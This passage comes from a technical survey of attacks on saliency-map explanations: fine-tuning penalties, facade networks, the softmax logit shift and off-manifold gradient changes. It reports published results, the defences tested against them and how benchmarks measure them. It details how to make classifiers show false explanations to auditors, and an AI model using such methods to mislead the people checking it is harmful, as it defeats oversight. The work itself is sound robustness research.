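An attack shows only the least that a map can change. An upper limit has to be derived mathematically. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) estimates the largest possible change in a map within a given budget when the class stays the same, and none of the 10 million attacked images in its experiments exceeded the estimate. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) guarantees a minimum similarity between the maps before and after any attack within the budget, though only for maps averaged over random changes to the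 image. A benchmark designer can report such a bound next to the attack's result. If the attack lowers the similarity by 50 per cent and the bound allows 55, a better attack could add little, but if the figures are 5 and 90, the method's robustness is still an open question.

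## Building manipulations of the model's weights

An attacker who controls the model can build false maps into its weights. Heo and colleagues, who introduced this kind of attack, continue training a finished classifier with a loss that penalizes both wrong predictions and maps that differ from what the attacker wants.

### The objective

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\mathcal{L}_C(\mathcal{D};w)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(\mathcal{D}_{\text{fool}};w,w_0)$$

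Here $w_0$ is the original weights and $w$ is the weights being trained. $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the cross-entropy classification loss, which averages $-\log p$ of the true class over the training images $\mathcal{D}$. $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the penalty on the maps of the images in $\mathcal{D}_{\text{fool}}$. The constant $\lambda$ controls how much the penalty counts relative to the classification loss. With $\lambda=2$, cutting the penalty by 0.1 offsets a rise of up to 0.2 in the classification loss.

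At each training step, the software computes the predictions and maps for a batch of images, adds the two losses, and adjusts the weights to lower the total. Grad-CAM's channel weights are gradients, so the software has to differentiate through a gradient computation. ReLU doesn't block this the way it does in attacks on the image. The function $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ has an input gradient of 6 at every positive $x$, so a small change to $x$ doesn't change the map. But raising the weight from 2 to 2.1 raises the gradient to 6.3, so training can change the map by adjusting the weights.

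Heo and colleagues fine-tuned VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 on the ImageNet training set. They chose $\lambda$ separately for each network and attack, with values from 0.25 to 15. The attacks targeted Grad-CAM and a variant of LRP that stops at a late layer instead of continuing to the pixels, which gives a coarse map like Grad-CAM's. Attacking pixel-level LRP directly "did not work well", they write in their published reply to the NeurIPS reviewers. But attacking the variant also altered the pixel-level maps, because LRP computes them from the relevance in the late layer. Below, "LRP" means the late-layer variant unless stated otherwise.

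### The penalties

Heo and colleagues use three penalties for passive fooling. In the formulas, $h_i(w)$ is the map of image $i$ for its true class, $n$ is the number of images and $d$ is the number of cells in a map.

**Location fooling** pulls every map towards one fixed mask $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{1}{d}\,\|h_i(w)-m\|^2$$

The mask is 1 in a border one seventh of the image wide and 0 elsewhere. On a 7 × 7 map, the border is one cell wide and covers 24 of the 49 cells. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) also directs maps to the edges of the image, but with a SHAM, whose entropy matches that of real maps.

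**Top-k fooling** lowers the scores of the cells $P_i$ that ranked in the top $k$ per cent under the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_{j\in P_i}|h_{i,j}(w)|$$

It places no condition on where the brightest region moves.

**Centre-of-mass fooling** pushes the map's centre of mass $C$ away from its original position:

$$\mathcal{L}_F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big\|C(h_i(w))-C(h_i(w_0))\big\|_1$$

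For a map with a single row of cells, the centre is $C=\sum_j j\,h_j/\sum_j h_j$. If a row of five cells has all its score in cell 3, the centre is at 3, and moving the score to cell 1 shifts the centre by 2. Splitting the score equally between cells 1 and 5 leaves the centre at 3, even though cell 3 is empty. The penalty therefore encourages lopsided maps, and a test based on the same quantity would miss a map whose score spreads evenly to both sides.

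**Active fooling** swaps the maps of two classes, $c_1$ and $c_2$:

$$\mathcal{L}_F=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\frac{1}{d}\Big(\|h_i^{c_1}(w)-h_i^{c_2}(w_0)\|^2+\|h_i^{c_2}(w)-h_i^{c_1}(w_0)\|^2\Big)$$

The first term makes the new map for "African elephant" resemble the old map for "fire engine", and the second does the reverse.

Passive fooling applies to any photograph, so the classification loss and the penalty can use the same images. Active fooling needs images that contain objects from both chosen classes. Heo and colleagues made 1,300 of them by arranging two elephant pictures and two fire engine pictures in a 2 × 2 block. They varied the positions so that the model could not learn a fixed location for each class. The penalty used 1,100 of these composites, while the classification loss used all of ImageNet. Heo and colleagues call this separation key to preserving accuracy, since it confines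 the training on false maps to the two chosen classes while ordinary training on all 1,000 classes continues. The composites don't need labels, because the penalty depends only on the maps.

### The fooling success rate

To measure the results, Heo and colleagues compute a test loss $t_i$ for each image and count how often it falls inside an interval $R$ that marks success:

$$\mathrm{FSR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}|}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\{t_i\in R\}$$

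The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the fooling success rate (FSR) is the share of images on which the attack worked. The test loss and the interval differ between the attacks.

| Fooling | Test loss for one image | Counts as success |
|---|---|:---:|
| Location | Mean squared difference from the border mask | 0 to 0.2 |
| Top-k | Score left on the cells that used to rank highest | 0 to 0.3 |
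| Centre of mass | Distance the centre moved, divided by the image diagonal | 0.1 to 1 |
| Active | Correlation with the other class's old map, minus correlation with the same class's old map | 0.5 to 2 |

Heo and colleagues set these limits by eye, comparing maps from successive stages of training with their test losses and judging when the map looked fooled. On a 7 × 7 map, a limit of 0.2 for location fooling is fairly sensible. A map with the same score in every cell has a test loss of at least 0.25, so it doesn't count as fooled. A map that scores 1 in some border cells and 0 everywhere else counts as fooled only if at least 15 of the 24 border cells score 1. The limit for the centre of mass is looser, at 32 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. A map can move that far and still cover much of a large object.

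The active measure uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank their cells in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. Suppose the new elephant map has a correlation of 0.6 with the old fire engine map and 0 with the old elephant map. The difference, 0.6, counts as a success. Correlations of 0.1 and −0.5 give the same difference, even though the new map then has little in common with the old fire engine map. A high success rate in active fooling therefore shows that the maps have moved away from the right object towards the other one, but they do not necessarily match the other object's maps.

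Because each attack has its own test loss and limit, an 80 per cent success rate for location fooling is not equivalent to an 80 per cent success rate for top-k fooling. A success rate based on a hard limit also does not show how close the failed attacks came, so a benchmark that uses one should publish the distribution of test losses too.

### Results on ImageNet

For the passive attacks, Heo and colleagues measured success on 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images that the attack had not used. Each cell in the table gives the success rates in per cent on Grad-CAM, LRP and gradient maps, in that order, with the attacked method in bold. The gradient maps, which come from the same late layer, were too noisy to use in an attack, so they serve only to check whether attacks on the other methods carry over.

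| Fooling | Network | Attack on Grad-CAM | Attack on LRP |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|
| Location | VGG19 | **89.2** / 5.8 / 0.0 | 0.8 / **87.5** / 66.8 |
| Location | ResNet50 | **97.3** / 0.8 / 0.0 | 42.1 / **83.2** / 81.1 |
| Location | DenseNet121 | **81.8** / 0.4 / 92.1 | 35.7 / **26.6** / 88.2 |
| Top-k | VGG19 | **96.0** / 30.9 / 0.1 | 31.5 / **96.3** / 9.8 |
| Top-k | ResNet50 | **99.9** / 5.3 / 0.3 | 46.3 / **61.5** / 19.3 |
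| Top-k | DenseNet121 | **98.3** / 1.9 / 3.7 | 62.3 / **53.8** / 66.7 |
| Centre of mass | VGG19 | **81.0** / 66.3 / 0.1 | 49.9 / **99.9** / 15.4 |
| Centre of mass | ResNet50 | **67.3** / 0.8 / 0.2 | 66.4 / **63.3** / 50.3 |
| Centre of mass | DenseNet121 | **72.7** / 21.8 / 29.2 | 66.8 / **51.9** / 28.8 |

Every attack fooled the method it targeted on more than half of the images, except location fooling through LRP on DenseNet121, which succeeded on 26.6 per cent. The table has no row for the unmanipulated networks. Their success rate would be zero by definition for centre-of-mass fooling, but some of their maps might already meet the criterion for location fooling, especially for small objects near the edge or for very diffuse gradient maps.

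Active fooling was much less reliable. Its rates come from the 200 composites that Heo and colleagues held out, and each cell lists the rate for the elephant map, then the fire engine map.

| Attacked method | Method measured | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| LRP | LRP | 94.5 / 95.0 | 34.0 / 31.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| LRP | Grad-CAM | 96.5 / 96.5 | 90.5 / 75.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
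| Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | 1.0 / 70.0 | 76.0 / 87.5 | 4.0 / 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | LRP | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The LRP attack on VGG19 swapped the two maps almost every time. The Grad-CAM attack on the same network moved the fire engine map but barely moved the elephant map. On DenseNet121, active fooling failed almost completely, even with the highest $\lambda$ in the study. Heo and colleagues suspect the failure is linked to the model's complexity. They also blame their cautious limit of 0.5, because some of the DenseNet121 pictures show scores spreading from one object to the other. One pair of classes and three networks are too few to tell whether DenseNet121 is harder to fool or just needed different training settings.

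### Uneven transfer

The first table also shows how well an attack on one explanation method works on another. Location fooling aimed at Grad-CAM on VGG19 fooled LRP on only 5.8 per cent of images. Averaged over the three networks and three passive attacks, models trained to fool Grad-CAM fooled LRP 15 per cent of the time, while models trained to fool LRP fooled Grad-CAM 45 per cent of the time. Heo and colleagues suggest that the attacks carry over because all these methods depend on gradients in some form, but they don't explain why attacks on LRP carry over more often.

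Individual results vary a lot around the averages. With the border mask on VGG19, attacks failed to transfer in either direction between LRP and Grad-CAM. The LRP attack fooled Grad-CAM on just 0.8 per cent of images, and the Grad-CAM attack fooled LRP on 6 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent when the attack targeted LRP itself. On DenseNet121, both location attacks fooled the gradient maps more often than the method they targeted. In active fooling on ResNet50, the attack on LRP had a success rate of 90.5 per cent for the elephant map on Grad-CAM but only 34.0 per cent on LRP itself.

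### What the false maps cost in accuracy

Heo and colleagues measured accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model ranks the correct class first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it ranks the correct class among the first five. Each cell lists the values for VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, in that order.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
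|---|:---:|:---:|
| Original | 72.4 / 76.1 / 74.4 | 90.9 / 92.9 / 92.0 |
| Location, LRP | 71.8 / 73.0 / 72.5 | 90.7 / 91.3 / 91.0 |
| Location, Grad-CAM | 71.5 / 74.2 / 73.7 | 90.4 / 91.8 / 91.6 |
| Top-k, LRP | 71.6 / 73.7 / 72.3 | 90.5 / 91.9 / 91.0 |
| Top-k, Grad-CAM | 72.1 / 74.7 / 73.1 | 90.6 / 92.0 / 91.2 |
| Centre of mass, LRP | 70.4 / 73.4 / 72.8 | 89.8 / 91.7 / 91.0 |
| Centre of mass, Grad-CAM | 70.6 / 74.7 / 72.4 | 90.0 / 92.1 / 91.0 |
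| Active, LRP | 71.3 / 74.7 / 71.9 | 90.3 / 92.2 / 90.5 |
| Active, Grad-CAM | 71.2 / 75.9 / 71.7 | 90.3 / 92.8 / 90.4 |

They summarise the losses as around 2 points of top-1 accuracy and 1 point of top-5. The top-1 losses average 1.6 points but vary widely. Active fooling of Grad-CAM lowered ResNet50's top-1 accuracy by 0.2 points, while location fooling through LRP lowered it by 3.1, from 76.1% to 73.0%. The larger drop means about 1,550 fewer correct answers, so the predicted class must have changed on at least that many images, and probably on more, since some wrong answers will have become right.

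For active fooling they also checked whether the loss of accuracy was concentrated in the two swapped classes, and concluded that it was not. The check used 50 validation images per class. Most figures moved by only a few images in either direction, but after the LRP attack on VGG19, top-5 accuracy for fire engines fell from 94 to 78 per cent (47 images to 39), while the same model lost 0.6 points over the whole validation set. A difference of eight images is weak evidence, but it doesn't support their conclusion.

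Part of the problem lies in the first term of the objective, which rewards correct labels rather than agreement with the original model. Suppose a photograph shows a wolf, and the original model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "wolf" 0.4. The classification loss is −log 0.4 = 0.92. If retraining reverses the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.51, so the objective rewards a changed prediction. A benchmark has to hold predictions fixed, so a better first term compares the new outputs with the old ones. Anders and colleagues, who built on this attack, use the squared difference $\|f'(x)-f(x)\|^2$. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), which applies the same two-part objective to other interpretability techniques, uses the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs. Other manipulations leave the outputs exactly unchanged.

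Another way to control the drop in accuracy is to limit it in advance. In *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026), malicious participants in federated learning submit false summaries of their explanations but must stay within set bounds on loss and accuracy. A benchmark could similarly let every attack lower accuracy by up to, say, 1 point and then compare success rates. Heo and colleagues' tables, by contrast, include one attack that lowered accuracy by 3.1 points and another that lowered it by 0.2.

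### The disagreement about SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, seemed to hold up much better. Heo and colleagues trained VGG19 to highlight the image border in its plain gradient maps, then checked the SmoothGrad maps. The network had lost around 10 points of top-5 accuracy (top-1, according to the graph's caption) by the time the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly fooled. They conclude that methods combining gradients from many points are much harder to fool than those using a single point, and they write the same of Integrated Gradients in their reply to the reviewers. This is plausible, since the attacker has to change the gradient throughout a neighbourhood of each image, and Dombrowski and colleagues also found SmoothGrad more robust than plain gradients when they manipulated images.

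Later results suggest the opposite. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) followed Heo and colleagues' procedure, using a ResNet18 and a penalty that pulled the input gradients towards the top left corner. The penalty did not change accuracy. Although it involved only plain gradients, the paper describes the SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps of the manipulated models as "entirely uninterpretable".

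One of their datasets, Hard MNIST, lets them score saliency maps numerically. Each image has a large handwritten digit on a coloured background, with smaller digits and patches of noise as distractions, so the pixels that should matter are known. If the digit covers 500 pixels, they compare those pixels with the 500 highest-scoring pixels of the map. The score is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so a perfect map scores 1.

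| Method | Original model | Manipulated model |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.002 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.158 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.040 |

SmoothGrad kept 63 per cent of its overlap, Grad-CAM 14 per cent and the input gradient 2 per cent. By this measure SmoothGrad was still the most robust of the three, and the damage to it was milder than the description suggests. On a second dataset, of chest X-rays, SmoothGrad's overlap fell to zero, but it was only 0.045 to begin with.

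The two studies differ mainly in how much accuracy the manipulation sacrificed. Heo and colleagues lost 10 points and Bhalla and colleagues lost none, probably because the latter's tasks were easier. All of Bhalla and colleagues' original models were more than 96 per cent accurate on problems with at most ten classes, which leaves a network plenty of spare capacity to learn false gradients. Heo and colleagues' VGG19 was 72.4 per cent accurate on 1,000 classes before manipulation.

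The way the attacker builds the model may matter just as much. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, worked with text classifiers and found in preliminary tests that fine-tuning like Heo and colleagues' noticeably reduced accuracy. They therefore left the original network alone and trained a small second one, the "facade", with the loss

$$-\lambda_g\sum_{j\in A}a_j-H(g(x)).$$

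The first term raises the scores $a_j$ of chosen words, such as the first word of every sentence. The second raises the entropy $H$ of the facade's predictions, so that it favours no class. Adding the outputs of the two networks gives a merged model whose predictions come from the original and whose gradients come mostly from the facade. The attacker can also interleave the weights of the two networks so that the merged model looks like one larger network.

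On film reviews, the merged model gave the same prediction as the original 99 per cent of the time. The merger raised the share of gradient maps that ranked the first word highest from 8.3 to 99.5 per cent, and the share of SmoothGrad maps from 7.9 to 98.3 per cent. For Integrated Gradients, the share rose only from 2.2 to 2.8 per cent. That method's scores sum to the difference between two outputs of the model, and a facade whose output barely varies can add little to that sum. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues also fine-tuned the original network to have small gradients. This raised the share for Integrated Gradients to 47.8 per cent on the reviews, but to only 5.6 per cent on a task about whether one sentence implies another.

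SmoothGrad's averaging therefore offered almost no protection in this experiment, and accuracy did not fall, though the result concerns text and may not hold for images. None of the three studies included SmoothGrad in the penalty. Doing so would take a lot of compute, because the attack would need about 50 gradient maps per image at every training step. Without such a test, a claim that SmoothGrad resists model manipulation rests only on attacks transferred from other explanation methods.

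### What the reviewers objected to

Several complaints from the three conference reviewers of Heo and colleagues' paper apply to any benchmark built on it. One reviewer doubted that composites of four pictures, with a single pair of classes, show much about two objects in an ordinary photograph, and proposed filtering an existing dataset for photographs that contain both objects. Heo and colleagues left a fuller study of active fooling to future work.

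The same reviewer found the fooling success rate too indirect and wanted a plain comparison of the maps before and after the manipulation, for example by rank correlation. Heo and colleagues correctly answered that a correlation cannot show whether location fooling worked, since a low correlation shows only that the map changed, not that it now highlights the border. But judging a method's stability requires knowing how far the map moved, as the reviewer wanted, and a benchmark can report both the success rate and the correlation.

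Another reviewer initially leaned towards rejection because important kinds of explanation method were missing. That exchange led to the SmoothGrad result, which the reviewer called very important because it was evidence of a real difference between methods.

The third reviewer asked how a regulator would interpret the false maps and whether they would look suspicious. Heo and colleagues responded with the income prediction experiment, in which the manipulated model kept its accuracy of 76.8 per cent. The area chair, who made the final recommendation, was not fully satisfied. The chair judged the submission's examples "far from being sufficient" and pointed out that parole and credit decisions do not use image networks of this kind. The chair still accepted the paper, but called it a "teaser" whose value had yet to be shown.

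The third reviewer also asked whether the false maps would survive if someone trained the model further on the original data with the original loss. Heo and colleagues ran an easier test, adding random noise to the weights of a manipulated ResNet50. Its accuracy fell much as the original's did, and the success rates did not change radically. They also showed that location fooling works on a network trained to withstand adversarial images. Neither experiment tests further training. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues mention such retraining as a possible defence, but say that because it changes the model, an auditor who sees the maps change as well cannot tell whether it removed a manipulation or merely produced a different model.

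## Checking that the classifier's predictions are preserved

A claim that a manipulation "preserved the predictions" can mean four different things. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| What stays the same | How to check it | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Compare the two models' shares of correct answers | Which images each model gets right |
| The predicted class of each image | Count the images on which the models agree | How confident the models are |
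| The probabilities on the data | Compare the probabilities image by image | The response to all other inputs |
| The probabilities on every input | Prove it from the way the model was built | The logits and the inner workings |

Each level implies the ones above it in the table. Heo and colleagues' accuracy figures, for example, address only average accuracy.

### Accuracy, agreement and confidence

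Suppose accuracy on 10,000 images falls from 76 to 74 per cent, so that the original model gets 7,600 right and the manipulated one 7,400. If $a$ images went from right to wrong and $b$ from wrong to right, then $a-b=200$. The original model got 2,400 images wrong, so $b$ can be anything from 0 to 2,400. The number of images that switched between right and wrong is $a+b=200+2b$, which is between 200 and 5,000. Predictions can also change from one wrong class to another without affecting accuracy. Prediction agreement could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 98 per cent.

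Engineers who update deployed models track how many predictions flip, which is the opposite of agreement. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, call this predictive churn and point out that an update can flip individual predictions even while it improves overall performance. If predictions agree on 97 per cent of 10,000 images, the churn is 300 predictions.

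Even a claim of equal accuracy needs more evidence than papers usually offer. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, criticise the habit of treating a statistically insignificant difference between two or three training runs as proof that two methods perform equally well. They recommend an equivalence test, in which the experimenter fixes a margin in advance, say one percentage point, and claims equality only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies within it. With that margin, an interval from −0.6 to 0.3 points would pass, but one from −1.4 to 0.6 would fail, even though it includes zero and the difference is therefore not significant.

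Such a test can need many runs. In one of Knopov and Shvai's case studies, two runs per method had about a 3 per cent chance of confirming equality within a margin of 0.01, on a measure of detection quality that runs from 0 to 1. An 80 per cent chance would have taken about twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal. The number of runs matters for general claims such as "this attack does not reduce accuracy", because another random seed would produce another manipulated model. For one finished pair of models and one set of images, the designer can simply count the predictions that differ.

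Two models that agree on the class may still differ in confidence. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.88 to 0.55 and that of "cat" rises by the same amount, the prediction is still "dog", but the model now weighs the evidence differently, so its saliency map may justifiably change. A convenient measure of the difference is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, here 0.33. It is best to report a high percentile as well as the average, since an average can hide large changes on a few images.

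### Adding the same function to every logit

One manipulation keeps the probabilities the same on every possible input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to all the logits. Softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{z_c+g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g}}=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{z_j}}=p_c$$

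The gradient of each logit, however, changes from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c+\nabla g$, and the attacker can choose $g$ freely.

Suppose an image has two pixels, both equal to 1, and a model has logits $z_{\text{dog}}=3x_1$ and $z_{\text{cat}}=x_1$. The logits are (3, 1) and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The gradient of the dog logit is (3, 0), which correctly shows that the second pixel has no effect. Adding $g(x)=10x_2$ to both logits changes them to (13, 11), but they are still 2 apart, so the probabilities are unchanged. The gradient of the dog logit, however, becomes (3, 10), and the map gives 77 per cent of its score to a pixel that has no influence on the classification.

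SmoothGrad doesn't protect against this shift, because the gradient of $10x_2$ is the same at every noisy copy of the image and averaging doesn't change it. Integrated Gradients of the logit likewise assigns the second pixel 10 times its distance from the baseline. The roughly 10 points of accuracy that Heo and colleagues lost when they tried to fool SmoothGrad were therefore due to their training procedure, and an attacker who uses the shift avoids that loss.

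Even active fooling can work without training if the software displays absolute values of the gradient. If the attacker subtracts $z_{\text{elephant}}+z_{\text{fire engine}}$ from every logit, the new elephant logit is $-z_{\text{fire engine}}$ and the new fire engine logit is $-z_{\text{elephant}}$. The absolute gradient maps of the two classes are therefore swapped exactly. This trick fails on Grad-CAM, whose ReLU removes negative scores.

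Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, apply the shift to Grad-CAM on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. Their $g$ is 10 times the sum of all channels in the top left cell of the last pooling layer. In their examples, the altered network's maps highlight the upper left corner whether the class is a soccer ball, a maze or a dog.

Grad-CAM's standard formula would give a slightly different result because it averages the gradient over all 49 cells of the grid, so this $g$ raises every channel weight by 10/49, or about 0.2. Each cell of the map, including those far from the corner, then gains about 0.2 times its total activation. A variant that multiplies each cell's activation by that cell's own gradient would light up only the corner. Anyone who reuses the attack should check its effect on the exact implementation under test.

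An attacker can highlight the corner under the standard formula by giving the network an extra feature map that is always 1 in the corner and 0 elsewhere, and adding 490 times its corner value to every logit. The channel weight and the new score in the corner are then both 490/49 = 10. Adding 490 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged in exact arithmetic, but 16-bit numbers of that size are 0.25 apart, so rounding would alter the probabilities. The outputs therefore need a numerical check even when the manipulation preserves them by construction.

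Some networks, including ResNet50, average the feature maps and then compute the logits with a single linear layer. In these networks, the attacker can add the same vector to every class's weights, without adding a new connection. This adds a weighted sum of the existing feature maps to the Grad-CAM map, with weights the attacker chooses, and leaves the architecture unchanged.

A reviewer of Heo and colleagues' paper asked whether false maps would survive further training. Lerma and Lucas show that their shift would, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to $g$ is zero. Weight decay, which is often added to training and shrinks all weights a little at each step, could still weaken the shift.

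The obvious remedy is to compute maps from probabilities instead of logits. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas derive the gradient of a probability:

$$\nabla p_c=p_c\Big(\nabla z_c-\sum_j p_j\nabla z_j\Big)$$

Adding $\nabla g$ to every $\nabla z_j$ does not change the gradient of the probability, because the probabilities sum to one and the two extra terms cancel. In the two-pixel example, the result is 0.88 × 0.12 × (2, 0) = (0.21, 0) both before and after the manipulation. However, this gradient shrinks when the predicted probability is close to one. At a probability of 0.9999, its leading factor is about 0.0001 instead of 0.105. Lerma and Lucas therefore favour probabilities in general but accept that Grad-CAM may do better with logits. *DiffGradCAM* cancels the shift by using differences between logits instead.

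### Changing the function away from the data

The construction of Anders and colleagues can still manipulate maps based on probabilities, because it preserves the classifier's outputs only on the data. Suppose the second pixel is 0 in every real image. The attacker can then add $10x_2$ to the dog logit alone. On the real image (1, 0), the logits are still (3, 1), but the gradient of the dog probability changes from (0.21, 0) to (0.21, 1.05).

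Photographs don't have a pixel that is always 0, but their pixels depend on one another in many ways, as income and taxes do in the loan example. Anders and colleagues assume that the data lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions inside an input space with $D$ dimensions, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Near any point of the surface, choose coordinates so that the first $d$ run along the surface and the other $D-d$ are zero on it.
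2. For each of those other coordinates $x_I$, add a term $v_I x_I$ to the function. The term is zero on the surface, so the output stays the same there, but the slope in that direction is now $v_I$, which the attacker chooses.
3. Blend these local functions into a single one, using smooth weights that sum to one everywhere. On the surface, the blend keeps both the outputs and the chosen slopes.

The new gradient matches the attacker's target in $D-d$ directions and the original gradient in the remaining $d$. If all scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, each of those $d$ directions adds at most 1 to the squared error. The mean squared error between the new map and the target is therefore at most $d/D$.

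For Fashion-MNIST, a set of 784-pixel pictures of clothes, Anders and colleagues estimate the surface with 30 dimensions, which would give a bound of 0.038. A map can meet this bound without resembling the target. If the target has a score of 0.5 in 5 per cent of the pixels and 0 elsewhere, a blank map has an error of only 0.0125. The theorem shows that the attacker controls nearly all directions, but experiments are needed to show whether the result looks like the target.

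The manipulated networks in these experiments were trained to reproduce the original networks' outputs while showing the number 42 in every saliency map. The structural similarity between the maps and the target was about 0.8. The table gives the accuracy of the original and manipulated networks in per cent.

| Attacked method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| None (original) | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
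| Input gradient | 98.84 | 94.58 | 91.77 |
| Gradient × input | 98.96 | 94.48 | 91.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 98.95 | 94.65 | 91.62 |
| LRP | 98.95 | 94.68 | 92.08 |

They summarise the change as about 0.2 per cent, which fits the two simpler datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the losses range from 0.4 to 0.9 points. The mean squared difference between the probabilities on CIFAR-10 was 0.0084 for the gradient attack. A complete flip from one certain class to another gives 0.2 when averaged over ten classes, so the whole figure could come from flips on about 4 per cent of the images or from small changes on all of them. An agreement rate, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same, would distinguish between these two possibilities.

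A benchmark should also include shifted data, meaning images that differ systematically from the training images, for example because they are darker or come from another camera. In the two-pixel model, the original and manipulated classifiers agree on ordinary test images, where the second pixel is 0. If the second pixel is −0.3 instead, the manipulated model's dog logit is 3 − 3 = 0 and its cat logit is still 1, so it predicts "cat" where the original predicts "dog".

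As a defence, Anders and colleagues project the gradient onto the surface of the data, which removes the part the attacker controls. In the example, the dog logit's gradient of (3, 10) becomes (3, 0) again. The surface is hard to find. For Fashion-MNIST, they fitted a flat plane through each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10, they had to train additional networks, which took about 48 hours on four graphics cards, and they describe doing this for ImageNet as resource-intensive and challenging.

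### Which methods an attacker can fool at no cost

| Map | Same function added to every logit | Function changed off the data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input or basic LRP of a logit | Fooled | Fooled (proved) |
| Integrated Gradients of a logit | Fooled | Fooled in experiments, with some loss of accuracy |
| Grad-CAM of a logit | Fooled | Outside the proof and the experiments |
| Gradient of a probability | Unaffected | Fooled, by the same argument as for logits |
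| Gradient of a probability, projected onto the data | Unaffected | Unaffected in theory |

If two models give the same probabilities on every input, the gradients of those probabilities are also the same. An attacker can then fool only methods that use the logits or the inner workings of the network. Grad-CAM is at risk because it uses the inner workings even when it starts from a probability. In the 3 × 3 example in the first section, the attacker moved the map by shifting weight between two channels with equal averages.

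The projected gradient of a probability depends only on how the probability changes along the surface on which the data lie. It is the only entry that resists both constructions, but only to the extent that the designer can estimate that surface.

In a benchmark, the softmax shift works best as a pass-or-fail check. It defeats every method in the table that starts from a single logit, however well the method does otherwise, so it cannot rank those methods. Ranking them requires trained manipulations, which succeed to different degrees and usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

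### The control model

When an attacker trains a model to manipulate its saliency maps, the penalty moves the maps towards the attacker's target, but further training on the classification loss may also move them by itself. A control model separates the two effects. It starts from the same weights as the manipulated model and is trained on the same images in the same order, with the same learning rate and number of steps, but its loss has no term for the maps ($\lambda=0$).

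Suppose the top-k intersection between the original and manipulated maps is 0.30. If the intersection between the original and control maps is 0.90, the attack accounts for most of the change, but if it is 0.40, most of the change would have happened without the attack. The same comparison helps with predictions. A manipulated model that agrees with the original on 96 per cent of images seems to preserve predictions poorly, but less so if the control agrees on only 96.5 per cent.

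*DiffGradCAM* compares pretrained ImageNet networks with the same networks after one epoch of fine-tuning on SHAMs, so the measured change in the maps includes any effect of the extra training itself.

How far the control drifts from the original network depends on the loss that remains without the map term. Training can still reduce Heo and colleagues' loss, so the control will drift. Anders and colleagues' loss is already zero at the start, so the control doesn't change, apart from side effects of training such as updated normalisation statistics. The softmax shift involves no training, so it needs no control.

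### How much equally accurate models differ

The control starts with the original's weights, so it shows only how a little extra training changes the maps. An auditor who has never seen the original has a different problem, because two honest developers with the same data and architecture would also get different maps. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports that networks that differ only in their random seed, or in a single training example, often disagree in both their predictions and their attributions. The softmax shift may be one reason, because training does not determine the part that all logits have in common. Lerma and Lucas note that two training runs could produce models with the same outputs and very different logit gradients.

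The most systematic measurements are in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (September 2026). Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, in the order of the training images, in dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), or in all three. For images they used a ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy hardly varied. When all three differed, with batches of 32 images, it averaged 86.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 (standard deviation 0.4 points) and 93.1 per cent on Fashion-MNIST (standard deviation 0.2 points).

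The predictions varied much more. At least two networks of similar accuracy gave different classes on up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images. On Fashion-MNIST the share was typically below 20 per cent. This share is called ambiguity. If 99 networks in a pool of 100 give an image the same class and one gives another, the image counts as ambiguous, though only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2 per cent, disagree about it. Ambiguity is therefore not the opposite of agreement between two models, and a benchmark should not use it as a baseline for that agreement.

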